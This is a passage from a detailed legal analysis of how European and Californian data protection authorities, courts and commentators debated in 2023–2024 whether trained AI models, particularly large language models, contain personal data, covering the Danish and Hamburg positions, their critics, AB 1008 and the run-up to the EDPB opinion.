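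The report covers lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accuracy and people's rights. It divides the processing into five stages: collecting training data, preparing it, training, handling prompts and answers, and training on prompts. The taskforce did not decide whether the model itself contains personal data, and the five stages do not include keeping or distributing the finished model, where that question matters most.

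On accuracy, the taskforce recognised that OpenAI trains its model to produce text that is not necessarily true, but pointed out that users are likely to believe what ChatGPT tells them about a person, so OpenAI should warn them clearly. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) presented this part of the report as a finding against OpenAI. The sentence it quoted makes a narrower point, that transparency measures, such as warnings, help to avoid misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) noted that the taskforce's views were also preliminary and did not bind any authority in its own investigation.

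The report helped the authorities coordinate more than it settled the law. It gave them a shared list of issues, but after a year of work they still had no common position on what a model is.

### The Danish answer

The Danish Data Protection Agency had already taken a position, although it had no complaint to decide. In October 2023 it published guidance for public bodies planning AI projects, with a short box on whether a model is itself personal data. The guidance, translated into English as *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities* (2023), states that a model "as a clear starting point does not in itself constitute personal data" and is only the result of processing such data. The agency compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures.

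The words "as a clear starting point" leave room for exceptions, but the authority named none. It wrote that some models are open to model inversion or membership inference attacks, which can make it possible to re-identify people from the training data. A successful attack may be a personal data breach, and the public body must then handle it as one. But in the authority's view, the risk of such an attack does not make the model personal data.

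This division is practical because a municipality can use a model without treating every copy as a file on citizens, but still has duties if something leaks. *Breyer* also offers some legal support, since it set aside means of identification that the law prohibits, so one could argue that an attack should not count if it is illegal. However, the box does not include this argument, and it does not cover a person who types an ordinary question and receives somebody's address.

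The Danish view also makes it hard to apply the idea of a breach. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure affecting personal data that someone is storing or otherwise processing. Suppose an attacker extracts a citizen's details from a municipality's model. If the municipality has kept its training files, one could say that the attack exposed the data in them. But if it has deleted them, the details can only have come from the model, which on the Danish view held no personal data. One could reply that the data came into existence during the attack, but then it is hard to see what the municipality had failed to protect.

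On 19 January 2024, the authority applied its view to a language model that Sønderborg, a municipality in southern Denmark, wanted to publish. It made its decision after the case had gone to the Danish Data Council. The council has a chair and seven other members, whom the justice minister appoints, and mainly decides individual cases that raise questions of principle, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport 2023*. The authority's secretariat, which had 78 staff at the end of 2023, does the daily work. The referral therefore suggests that the authority thought the case raised a question of principle beyond Sønderborg's project.

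The Danish approach is harder to defend when a municipality publishes its model. If the model is not personal data, releasing it discloses nobody's data. But the rules on breaches offer little help if someone later finds a way to extract personal details. A municipality that runs a model on its own server can watch for suspicious queries and shut the model down. Once it has published the parameters, an attacker can work on a private copy, and the municipality may never find out.

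Nasr and colleagues published their extraction of training text from ChatGPT in late November 2023, after the Danish guidance but before the Sønderborg decision. The guidance mentions inversion and membership inference, the attacks lawyers had focused on since 2018, but not text extraction, which is the more serious problem for language models.

Hamburg's authority relied on the Danish position in July 2024, but that position has since lost support in Denmark. In *Kammeradvokaten's Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser (2025)*, the Danish government's lawyers concluded that courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Microsoft's Copilot.

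### When statistics reveal a person

The Danish argument centres on comparing a model to a statistical report, but statistics can reveal information about individuals even when every published figure describes a group.

The simplest cases involve small groups. Suppose a report on a team of three gives their mean age as 40, their median age as 35 and the youngest member's age as 30. The ages must add up to 120, so the oldest member is 55. The report doesn't single out that person, but anyone who knows the team can work out their age from it.

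Figures about larger groups can also reveal one person's data, because people can compare them. If a company publishes the monthly salary bill of a 200-person office, and Anna Berg's departure is the only change between May and June, subtracting June's total from May's gives her salary, although neither total would reveal it alone.

The number of figures also matters, because every exact statistic limits what the underlying records can be. With enough independent figures, it may be possible to work out the records. Even averages over large groups can reveal who was in them. In 2008, the geneticist Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use a group's published averages to tell whether that person belonged to it. The US National Institutes of Health then removed such averages from open access. The attack closely resembles membership inference against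 a model.

Statistical offices guard against these problems by withholding figures for small groups, rounding numbers, adding random noise and checking new tables against those they have already published. Statistical reports are anonymous because of these steps, and a model would also need deliberate protection to be anonymous. Differential privacy offers a comparable safeguard, but developers have to build it into training and accept its drawbacks.

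The comparison works well for many of the models a Danish municipality might have had in mind in 2023. A formula with twenty coefficients, fitted to 50,000 old cases to predict how long a new one will take, has little room to retain anything about one citizen. A large language model has billions of parameters. That alone does not prove it retains personal details, since its training text is vast too, but experiments had shown that some of these models reproduce names and telephone numbers. Such a model is more like a report with a few patients' files left in the appendix. The Danish authority's condition was that the report contain "only" conclusions and aggregated data, and the dispute was over whether a language model meets that condition.

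### Other authorities in the first half of 2024

Most other authorities published advice on AI in these months without giving a general answer. Some had chosen topics that let them avoid it.

Germany's federal and state authorities, including Hamburg's, issued joint guidance on 6 May for organisations that select and use AI applications. They left the question open but leaned away from Denmark's position. They warned that filtering a model's output does not generally count as erasure, because the data behind an answer might remain in the model in a form that can be linked to a person. The authorities thought it possible for a model to hold personal data but did not explain how to tell when one does.

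In its first set of AI sheets, finalised in April, the French authority, the CNIL, avoided the question of whether the GDPR covers a trained model's parameters. The sheets deal with how developers define a purpose, find a legal basis, reuse existing data and assess the risks before a model is in use. All of this advice applies to the training data, whatever the status of the finished model.

In Britain, the ICO opened a series of consultations on generative AI in January 2024. By June it had asked for views on the legal basis for collecting web data, the purposes for which developers may use data, accuracy and individual rights. It left its 2020 guidance in place, under which some models contain personal data and others do not. The ICO gathered evidence from developers and the public before settling its views, which the Danish authority had not visibly done before publishing its short box.

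Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, chairs the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, known as the Berlin Group. The group brings together staff of data protection authorities, other officials, researchers and non-governmental organisations from around the world. It adopted a paper on language models at a meeting in Oslo on 18 and 19 June 2024, according to the BfDI's *Berlin Group with new projects and working papers* (2024). It then held a written vote so that members who had not attended could take part.

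The paper came out on 27 December, ten days after the Board adopted its opinion. In the BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024), the commissioner described the paper as explaining the risks to data protection and how understanding the technology can help reduce them. The commissioner took no position there on whether a model is personal data. Any influence the group's technical knowledge had in 2024 must have come through its members, because authorities and developers outside the group could not read the paper until the end of the year.

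## July to October 2024: Hamburg says no, others disagree

The office of Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) took the Danish position further. On 15 July 2024 it published *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a ten-page discussion paper in German and English. In it, the commissioner argued that no large language model stores personal data.

The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had first presented this view publicly in early May. His staff then defended it at conferences and discussed it with academics, companies and public bodies, according to Strassemeyer's *Datenschutz im Hanse-Stil* (2024), a sympathetic editorial in a German privacy journal. In *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models*, Fuchs (2024) wrote that authorities could not just examine a technology for years and then publish supposedly final positions, but also had to put forward theses that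 others might refute. Critics began challenging Hamburg's theses within days.

### From tokens to "no personal data"

The argument begins with how a language model receives text. A typical tokeniser splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) into eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. None of these is specific to Mia Müller. The token "ogen" also ends the word "personenbezogen" (relating to a person), and "gel" can begin "gelb" (yellow).

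The HmbBfDI's second premise is that training removes references to particular people and leaves only general patterns. The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in relation to other tokens. According to the HmbBfDI, the model keeps only weighted relations of this kind. It has learned that in certain contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", effort), but it has no entry for "Mia Müller". On this view, everything a model writes is new text, even when it resembles the training data.

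The authority then turned to the case law of the Court of Justice, which has treated internet addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the codes in which advertisers record users' consent as personal data. In the HmbBfDI's reading, each of these items acts as a placeholder for a particular person, or for something belonging to that person. It argued that tokens such as "M" and "ia" do not, and that embeddings only describe how the language works, so the information in the model doesn't "relate to" anyone.

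If that is right, there is no need to ask whether somebody could identify the person, which is the other half of the legal definition. So it doesn't matter who has the model or what tools they own.

In a footnote, the HmbBfDI rejected the comparison between a model and an encrypted file. Encryption matches every plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so anyone with the right key can restore the original in full. The HmbBfDI pointed out that no key restores a model's training data "completely and comprehensively".

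### If someone extracts the data anyway

Researchers had already made language models output real names and telephone numbers. The HmbBfDI doubted that this proved the models store personal data in the legal sense.

The Hamburg authority argued first that a model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence, so a plausible personal detail in an answer is not conclusive. It also relied on *Breyer*, which excludes means of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. Attacks on models, it said, need expertise and time that ordinary users lack. To show that an output comes from the training data, a researcher needs that data for comparison, and developers rarely publish all of it. Developers also tend to fix the weaknesses that researchers find. Anyone who deliberately gets around such protection might be breaking section 202a of the German Criminal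 Code, which punishes unauthorised access to specially secured data.

The authority set aside membership inference and model inversion. In its view, these attacks show only how likely it is that a developer used certain data in training, not what the model stores.

The wording here is more cautious than in the theses. The HmbBfDI called it "doubtful" that extraction proves storage, and wrote that attacks "could be considered" disproportionate. The paper's first thesis states without such reservations that models store no personal data.

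### Three theses and their consequences

The first thesis is that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, although an AI system built on it may process personal data, especially in its output. The second is that people's rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply to the model, but do apply to at least the system's input and output. The third is that developers must comply with the GDPR during training, but that a breach at that stage does not affect whether the model can lawfully be used in a system later.

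Suppose a company's chatbot gives Anna Berg a wrong date of birth. On the Hamburg view, she can ask the company for the chatbot's inputs and outputs about her and demand a correction or, where the conditions are met, erasure, but she cannot demand a change to the model. The company could filter the output, but another company using the same model would need its own filter, and she would have to make a new request to that company.

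Under this position, organisations that use AI can keep a model on their own servers without needing a legal basis, and they are not responsible for the developer's breaches. But the HmbBfDI also told them to add their own filters to the developer's safeguards to prevent the extraction of training data. That advice does not fit easily with the claim that the model contains no personal data to extract. The authority could reply that it was protecting people from the output, whatever its source.

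HmbBfDI applied the same approach to LLMoin, a chatbot that Hamburg's city government runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), records that it insisted on filters so that the city could honour people's rights. Fuchs saw this as the purpose of the theses. He denied that they weakened data protection and wanted to concentrate it where it works best, on training and output.

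### A whole made of impersonal parts

Critics agree that the token "ller" contains no information about Mia Müller, but they object that the same is true of the individual characters in a letter about her. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by David Rosenthal of the Swiss law firm VISCHER, compares a model to a scanned CV, which is personal data even though the image file contains only numbers for pixels.

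Rosenthal also thought the paper looked at the wrong part of the model. Embeddings are only the first stage. Further layers of calculation combine the tokens of a prompt and hold much of what the model has learned. The relevant relation is therefore between a whole phrase, such as "Mia Müller was born on", and the tokens likely to come next, rather than between "Mü" and "ller". Even Strassemeyer, who agreed with most of the theses, found the paper's account of how a model represents knowledge a little too simple.

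His main example was Donald Trump, whose birthday GPT-4o gave as 14 June 1946 however the question was worded and without a web search. VISCHER asked where the date could come from if not from the model. Hamburg's best reply would be that the model composed the sentence afresh, but some databases also assemble their answers from separate pieces, and composing a new sentence does not explain how the model gets the date right.

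This refutes the claim that a language model never holds personal data, but it does not show that models hold everything they were trained on. VISCHER noted that GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, while its training text came to about 45 terabytes, roughly 128 times as much, so most details must be lost. Rosenthal concluded that a model mainly retains facts that are repeated often, which would mostly affect public figures. The experiments on GPT-2 suggest this is too reassuring, since that model also reproduced usernames that appeared in a single document.

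The premise about case law is weaker still. An examiner's comment on an exam script does not itself identify the candidate. In *Nowak* it was personal data because of what it said about the candidate, while the identification came from elsewhere. The Hamburg argument conflates the two by requiring the information itself to point to a person. VISCHER made a similar point about Article 4(1) of the GDPR, which mentions identifiers as only one way of linking information to somebody. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) at first kept its position, repeating in early 2025 that models lack the "identifier" required by the case law.

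### The prompt as a key

If the model lacks an identifier, the user can supply one. When someone types "When was Anna Berg born?", the prompt contains the name and the model adds the date. Rosenthal therefore treated the prompt as a means of identification, comparable to the internet provider's records in *Breyer*.

The comparison with encryption looks stronger this way. Hamburg was right that no key restores all the training data, but the GDPR protects even a single date of birth, so a key that recovers one person's data is enough for that person. David Vasella, another Swiss lawyer, conceded on datenrecht.ch that a model has no one-to-one relation between content and output. But a model that links the pieces of a Swiss official's name to each other and to his office can still state who holds the office. Vasella thought it could hardly matter whether the model stores that statement as plain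 text or in some very indirect form.

The prompt can also contain the personal data itself. A model asked for a love letter to Amelia Smith from Manchester needn't have held anything about her. To separate such cases, Rosenthal proposed three steps:

1. Establish who writes the prompts and who reads the answers.
2. Ask whether these people are reasonably likely to enter prompts that draw out personal data not already in the prompt, and whether the readers can tell whom the data concern.
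3. Vary the wording and the "temperature", a setting that controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens, and see whether the answer stays the same.

He tried the third step on Max Schrems, the subject of noyb's complaint about a wrong birthday. In German, GPT-4o gave 9 October 1987 at a temperature of 0, 14 October at 0.5 and 3 October at 1. When asked for the "date of birth" instead of the "birthday", it gave 11 October. VISCHER concluded that the model held the month and year but was guessing the day. But when the question used the name "Maximilian Schrems", 11 October had a relatively high probability, so the model did seem to hold that date, linked to the longer name.

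The test is useful because it replaces a general claim about models with something an authority could check. It is rough, though, because Rosenthal reported only one date for each setting. Repeated runs would better show how strongly the model prefers a particular day, although it could consistently give the wrong one. The result for the two names is a problem for anyone handling an access request, because what they find depends on how they ask.

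His second step has the larger legal consequences. Under this relative approach, a model holds personal data for those who can be expected to ask it about people, but not for a company that only uses it to tidy up contracts. VISCHER expected many, perhaps most, business uses to be of the second kind. A provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures, but could argue that its model holds no personal data about anyone else until someone asks about them.

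That last step is hard to accept because people often look up neighbours, job applicants and former classmates, and some will use a chatbot open to everyone to do it. The approach would protect Anna Berg only once somebody could show that users were asking about her, and the provider holds the chat logs needed to show that.

Hamburg's best defence against the whole argument is that the parameters must first relate to a person before it matters whether a prompt can identify that person. But this defence depends entirely on the reading of the case law that *Nowak* makes doubtful.

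### Attacks, costs and coincidence

The Hamburg paper's account of extraction is narrower than the research it cites. The HmbBfDI described extraction as happening with models "optimized for specific tasks through fine-tuning", meaning further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. But its footnotes cite the 2020 extraction of contact details from GPT-2, which had no such tuning, and the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, where tuning for conversation had mostly hidden the problem. Fine-tuning on a hospital's letters or a company's emails could still add new personal data to a model, so Hamburg's advice to use synthetic data where possible is sensible.

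Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, contradicted the paper on this point a year later in a submission to Germany's federal commissioner, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025). She wrote that researchers had by then extracted training data, including personal data, from every relevant pre-trained language model. With chatbots, a simple prompt beginning "Who is" could be enough. Pesch had already argued in a 2023 article with the computer scientist Rainer Böhme that such models are personal data.

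The HmbBfDI rightly noted that the $200 spent on attacking ChatGPT paid only for the queries, not for the researchers' expertise and time or for comparing the output with text from the web. However, the researchers needed that comparison to prove that ChatGPT had memorised the text. Somebody who extracts a telephone number can check it by ringing it. Expertise also matters less once a method is public, and a developer cannot block the method in copies of a model that others have downloaded.

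Hamburg also wrote that only scientists currently go to such lengths. Pesch drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because privacy researchers keep successfully attacking public general-purpose models, some people are highly likely or even certain to be identified. The GDPR counts means of identification that "another person" may use, and that includes researchers. But Pesch accepted that nobody can yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, and that a model may legally be anonymous despite a possible attack if identification is unlikely in practice.

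The argument from illegality applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Bypassing a chatbot's safeguards might be an offence, but asking an ordinary question doesn't require bypassing them. It is also hard to see what barrier would protect a model whose developer has published its parameters. VISCHER considered the whole discussion of attacks irrelevant, since a normal prompt had been enough to obtain Trump's birthday.

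Coincidence can plausibly explain some outputs, such as when a model places a man called Müller in Berlin, where it may be guessing from the size of the city. But it is a poor explanation for a full postal address, or for a date of birth that a model repeatedly gets right. A better test would ask the same question about many private individuals and compare the share of correct answers with what informed guessing would achieve. Hamburg was entitled to ask for such evidence, but its absence in a particular case does not show that no model stores personal data.

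### Is "storage" the right question?

Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, accepted nearly all of Hamburg's technical account but rejected its conclusion. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they agreed that a language model is not a database and does not technically "store" personal data. They thought this was irrelevant because the GDPR defines its terms by function, not technology.

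Critics of Hamburg's position applied the Article 29 Working Party's test, under which information can relate to a person by its content, purpose or result. Hamburg had looked only at content and found that tokens have none. The critics argued that if a company offers a model as a chatbot and people ask it about others by name, the answers can affect those others, so the tokens relate to them by purpose and result.

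The two lawyers also compared chatbots with search engines. The Court of Justice holds a search engine's operator responsible because a list of results for a person's name can seriously affect that person's privacy, beyond any effect of the original web pages. A chatbot's answer about a named person may have the same effect. They objected to the Danish comparison with a statistical report for the same reason, since nobody can query such a report by name.

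In their IAPP article, Moerel and Storm raised a practical worry about companies that rent access to a model running on the developer's servers. Such a company usually cannot retrain the model. They argued that if only the company has to answer Anna Berg's request, the developer has no duty to act, even though only the developer can solve the problem properly. They wanted the developer and the company to share responsibility, and noted that the main developers already accept requests and block incorrect answers. For models that anyone can download, they thought the company using the model could install the safeguards itself. Hamburg would reply that an output filter is such a safeguard, and that a company renting a model can install one too.

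The functional view also has difficulties. If information is personal data because its use may affect somebody, the category becomes very wide, as Purtova had warned in 2018. The search engine cases mainly settle who is responsible for results, and a court could hold a developer responsible for a chatbot's answers without deciding what the parameters contain. Storage is also relevant in those cases, since in *Google Spain*, its 2014 judgment on search engines, the Court of Justice listed storage on Google's servers among the operations that counted as processing. And if nobody is running the model, there are no answers to assess, so the question of what the file contains remains.

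On security, Moerel and Storm wrote that Hamburg was "turning the GDPR upside down", since protecting data well does not take the data outside the law. Their argument is convincing when applied to the company that controls the safeguards and could remove them, but less so for outsiders, because the legal test of identifiability considers how much effort they would need to identify someone.

Hamburg's third thesis found more support. VISCHER agreed that a breach in training does not make every later use of a model unlawful, and would hold the later user responsible only if the unlawfully used data remain in what that user processes. The IAPP article was stricter, arguing that a company would probably infringe the principles of fairness and accountability if it kept using a model after it was established that the developer had designed and trained it in breach of the GDPR.

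### The other German authorities

Before July 2024, several German authorities had left open whether models hold personal data. On datenrecht.ch, Vasella listed the Baden-Württemberg authority's 2023 paper, the Bavarian authority's January 2024 checklist and the joint guidance of May 2024. He observed that all of them allowed for personal data in models and called for case-by-case examination, but none gave a detailed analysis. Hamburg, by contrast, gave reasons that others could dispute.

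The heads of the federal and state authorities, who meet as the Datenschutzkonferenz, discussed AI at a retreat in Speyer at the end of August. In a press release of 2 September, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2024) stated that a close analysis of generative models shows that "in den allermeisten Fällen" (in the great majority of cases) the processing of personal data cannot be ruled out. Moerel and Storm cited this against Hamburg. But the preceding sentence in the press release is about training models, and Hamburg had never denied that training can involve personal data. The press release does not mention the Hamburg paper and can be read as either contradicting it or being consistent with it.

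It does mention a journalist from Baden-Württemberg whom a common AI product had described as the perpetrator of various crimes he had reported on. The case shows why the dispute extends beyond accurate copies. If the model itself produced the accusation, it had probably linked the journalist's name to the crimes in his articles and got the relation wrong. The false statement may not have appeared in any training document, so a search for copied text could miss it, even though it is plainly about him.

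Baden-Württemberg's authority, the LfDI, gave the fullest official reply. It had published *Legal bases in data protection for the use of artificial intelligence* as a discussion paper in November 2023. On 17 October 2024, after the Irish authority had put the question to the Board, the LfDI released an updated version, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*. In it, the authority argues that even someone who accepts the Hamburg and Danish view must check, before making a model available, whether other people can obtain personal data from it. For this check, the provider has to consider the whole AI system, not just the model.

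The authority limited the provider's responsibility to prompts that the provider can reasonably expect, such as "Who is [name]?" A provider need not answer for everything a model produces when the prompt already gives a person's name, date and place of birth and home town, and asks what crime they are accused of committing on a certain day. This resembles Rosenthal's approach, but the authority did not limit the expected questions to those about public figures, so its version is more useful to Anna Berg.

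LfDI Baden-Württemberg wrote that a model may have to count as personal data if membership inference or model inversion attacks are possible, citing the 2018 article by Veale and colleagues. Hamburg had excluded these attacks as irrelevant to storage. The Baden-Württemberg authority added that an attack must be reasonably likely, so providers need to reassess the risk regularly as technology changes. A&O Shearman's English summary, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, omits this condition, which makes the position sound stricter than it is.

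In one passage, the authority comes closer to Hamburg's position. If somebody asks for a named person's birthday and gets a wrong answer, the authority thought one could usually assume that the name occurs many times in the model and doesn't point to one identifiable person, though the context of the prompt might change that. This assumption is reasonable for a common name such as Mia Müller but not for a rare one, and a wrong answer may have other causes. The authority described its thoughts as work in progress and expected that they might soon be out of date.

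Hamburg may have since abandoned its position. Pesch reported, citing two independent but unnamed sources, that the authority expressly gave it up at a 2025 hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

### California's answer

In August, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) presented the Hamburg finding as part of an international dispute. Within a month, California's legislature had taken the opposite position by passing AB 1008, which says that AI models can hold personal information under the state's privacy law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

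AB 1008 amends the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents rights over the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. Under the amended definition, personal information can exist in physical formats, such as paper, in digital formats, such as text files, and in "abstract digital formats". The last group includes compressed or encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", so the law groups AI with encrypted files, a comparison that Hamburg had rejected.

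The GDPR covers "any information" without listing formats, and considers how much effort identification would take. AB 1008 refers only to what a system is capable of outputting, so on a literal reading even an expensive and unlikely attack could be enough. The word "can" softens this a little, because the amendment does not declare every AI system to be personal information. The information must still meet the Act's general definition, which requires a reasonable link to a particular consumer or household.

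The Californian text also refers to systems, while the European dispute is about models. A chatbot with web search is capable of outputting a birthday that its model never held. A developer might also argue that a reliable filter makes its system incapable of outputting a birthday that the model's parameters encode. The amendment does not specify whether a file of parameters stored on a server counts as a system by itself.

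In other respects, Californians have less protection than Europeans. The Act excludes much publicly available information, including information that a business reasonably believes people lawfully made public themselves, whereas the GDPR has no general exception for published data. The Act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, which would rarely include text that a developer gathered from other people's websites. Even where the right applies, AB 1008 contains no instructions for removing one person's information from a trained model.

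## September to December 2024: how the European opinion was made

The Irish Data Protection Commission was the lead authority for many large technology companies. In the summer of 2024, it was dealing with two that wanted to train language models on their users' posts. Both backed down, one of them only temporarily, before the authorities had agreed on what the law required.

### Meta and X

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train a model on public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram, and the DPC raised concerns, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that noyb complained in 11 European countries, asking authorities to stop Meta's new privacy policy before it took effect in late June. On 14 June, the DPC announced that Meta had paused its plans. Meta said it was "disappointed" because European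 authorities had known of the plans since March and it had incorporated their feedback (Irish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*).

Hamburg's commissioner supported the Irish authority against Meta, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. This support was consistent with the theses Hamburg published a month later, which said that the GDPR applied to training a model but not to the finished model.

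In July, X changed its settings so that users in the EU had to opt out of having their public posts used to train Grok, xAI's model, as Euronews (2024) reported. X had already been processing posts for this purpose since 7 May. On 8 August, the Irish Data Protection Commission urgently applied to the Irish High Court for an order to stop the processing. It had never used this power before, and neither had any other lead authority, according to its statement *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The judge remarked that X had not introduced safeguards until months after the processing began, and even then not for all users at once.

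The case ended on 4 September, when X made its commitment permanent. On the same day, the Irish Data Protection Commission announced its request to the Board in *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X’s AI tool* (2024). The lawyers Kelly and O'Shea had already noted during the X case that the authority intended to involve the Board.

X's commitment covered the posts, but the authority's two statements on the case do not mention the parameters of any model that X had already trained on them, although the judge had understood that such training was under way. If those parameters retained personal data, X would also need a legal basis for continuing to use the model. The Irish authority had no agreed answer on whether parameters retain personal data, and it had complaints about several other companies to decide. It also opened an inquiry into Google's development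 of its PaLM 2 model that summer, according to Mondaq's *Data Protection, Technology and Innovation Client Update July to September 2024* (2024).

### What the Irish authority asked

The Irish Data Protection Commission had never requested an opinion under Article 64(2) before, as McCann FitzGerald's *All I Want For Christmas Is…An EDPB Opinion* (2025) points out. The Board was already planning guidelines on related subjects, but the Irish authority wanted a common position on as many of the contentious issues as it could get, "as soon as is reasonably possible". It limited the request to the GDPR and the parallel directive for law enforcement, excluding other laws such as the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

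The authority's request defined "AI model" broadly enough to cover both a simple formula that predicts waiting times and a large language model. The authority adopted this definition only to avoid misunderstandings in the request, because the AI Act does not expressly define the term. The EDPB accepted the definition and limited its opinion to models trained on personal data.

Only the first of the four questions was about what a model contains. The second was how developers that rely on legitimate interests to train a model should show that this legal basis is appropriate. Here the authority distinguished between data that a company collects directly from people, as Meta and X do, and data from elsewhere, such as other people's websites. The third was the same question about the period after training. The fourth was how training a model on unlawfully processed data affects its later use.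 The authority asked this separately for models that process personal data and models that don't, so the answer to the fourth question depended partly on the answer to the first.

In the background to these questions, the authority asked whether a "reduced format" of the training data is still personal data, and whether it matters if the developer deletes the originals. It also suggested in a footnote that building a model into an AI system might provide the means to re-identify people. That suggestion is close to Rosenthal's argument that a prompt can work as a key.

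It cited little research. One footnote refers to material on membership inference and model inversion from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and to the 2018 article by Veale, Binns and Edwards. It omits the extraction experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which were stronger evidence against Hamburg's position. The EDPB partly filled this gap by listing six publications on extraction as examples in its opinion, including the GPT-2 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues' work on faces and a catalogue of attacks by the US standards agency NIST. That list also omits the 2023 attack on ChatGPT.

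### "In all cases"

Because the first question was about "all cases", one counterexample justified answering no. It did not have to be a language model. The support vector machine in the British guidance of 2020 would have been enough.

The EDPB gave two other examples of models that hold personal data: a model tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to supply personal data from its training when asked about a person. Their purpose requires them to hold this data, so nobody has to measure how much they memorise. The Board also considered models with other purposes and concluded from the research that personal data can be extracted from them in some cases. But it did not have to decide whether GPT-4o, Llama or Grok holds personal data.

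A bare "no" would therefore have contradicted the national authorities less than it might seem. The Danish position left room for exceptions. Hamburg's thesis allowed no exceptions but covered only large language models, so a model that imitates someone's voice does not refute it. To disagree with Hamburg, the Board also had to consider models that retain personal data unintentionally.

Asking whether most models hold personal data would have required a survey of models that nobody had carried out. The narrower wording made agreement easier, though the published text of the request does not explain why the Irish authority chose it. The follow-up questions, on when a model might hold personal data and how a developer can prove that it doesn't, had more practical value. When the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) summarised its request after the opinion came out, it gave the first question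 as "Under what circumstances may an AI Model be considered as ‘anonymous’?", which assumes that some models are anonymous and some are not.

### Fourteen weeks

The Chair of the Board, Anu Talus, and the Irish authority agreed on Friday 13 September that the file was complete, and the Board's secretariat circulated it on Monday 16 September. The normal limit of eight weeks from that Monday would have expired on 11 November. Talus extended it because the subject was complex, and A&O Shearman's *EDPB calls for alignment between GDPR and EU digital legislation* (2024) gives the new deadline as 23 December, fourteen weeks after circulation. The Board adopted the opinion on 17 December.

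Companies and organisations had meanwhile written to the Board urging a public consultation. On 17 September the members discussed these letters but postponed a decision until October (minutes of the EDPB's *96th Plenary meeting*, 2024), which used up three of the fourteen weeks.

The minutes of the EDPB's *97th Plenary meeting* (2024) record the October discussion. Some members feared that, with such short deadlines, a consultation would favour powerful stakeholders who could respond quickly. The majority nevertheless decided to hold a remote event, "without considering this as a precedent", citing AI's exceptional impact on society and the particular value of outside knowledge on a fast-moving technology. In November, the members unanimously commissioned best practices for opinions of this kind, according to the *98th Plenary meeting* (2024).

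For guidelines, by contrast, the Board usually adopts and publishes a full text, then invites anyone to comment in writing before it adopts a final version. At the same October meeting, it gave the public six weeks to comment on its guidelines on legitimate interests. In December, it allowed eight weeks, because of the holidays, for comments on its guidelines on requests for data from authorities outside the EU (EDPB's *99th Plenary meeting* (2025)).

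The October minutes also show how written comments changed another document. The Board had first adopted guidelines on the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on matters such as cookies, in November 2023, and was now finishing them. The member in charge of the text explained which objections the Board had received and what the drafters had changed in response. This process took eleven months, longer than the deadline for an opinion allows. Under the faster procedure for opinions, nobody outside the Board could comment on its reasoning about AI models before it became final.

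### The event of 5 November

The Board opened registration at ten in the morning on 15 October and closed it the same day, according to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on ‘AI models’* (2024). European associations, NGOs, companies, law firms and academics could apply, with one participant each and at most 150 in total. The EDPB's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the stakeholder event* (2024) asked for people with technical knowledge. Places generally went to whoever applied first, which favoured organisations able to react within hours, an advantage some members had worried about. The limit of one participant each reduced this advantage a little, and the Board reserved the right to favour some applicants to secure expertise and diversity of views.

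*EDPB Consultation on AI Models* (2024), a notice about Theodore Christakis's participation, says the consultation involved over 150 experts and ran from 9.30 to 16.00. If everyone had spoken, each would have had less than three minutes. The Board set two topics. The first was how to tell whether a particular model still processes personal data, on which the Board wanted mainly technical advice. The second was how developers who rely on legitimate interests should balance those interests against people's rights.

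Barczentewicz (2024) published an account of the discussion, *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?*, on the same day. He is a legal scholar who took part and opposed a wide reading of the GDPR. He did not name the other speakers.

Some participants argued, much as Hamburg had, that a language model learns statistical patterns and is not a database of personal data. NGO representatives replied that people can extract personal data with the right prompts. They saw an "arms race" between those who protect the data and those who find new ways to extract it, and concluded that the only reliable solution was not to use personal data at all.

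Participants also disagreed about which tests an authority should consider. Some wanted to count only normal, intended use of a model, while others insisted on including hacking and adversarial prompts. Neither position fully matches the GDPR's test of identifiability, under which an unintended use counts if it is realistic, but a very difficult attack may not.

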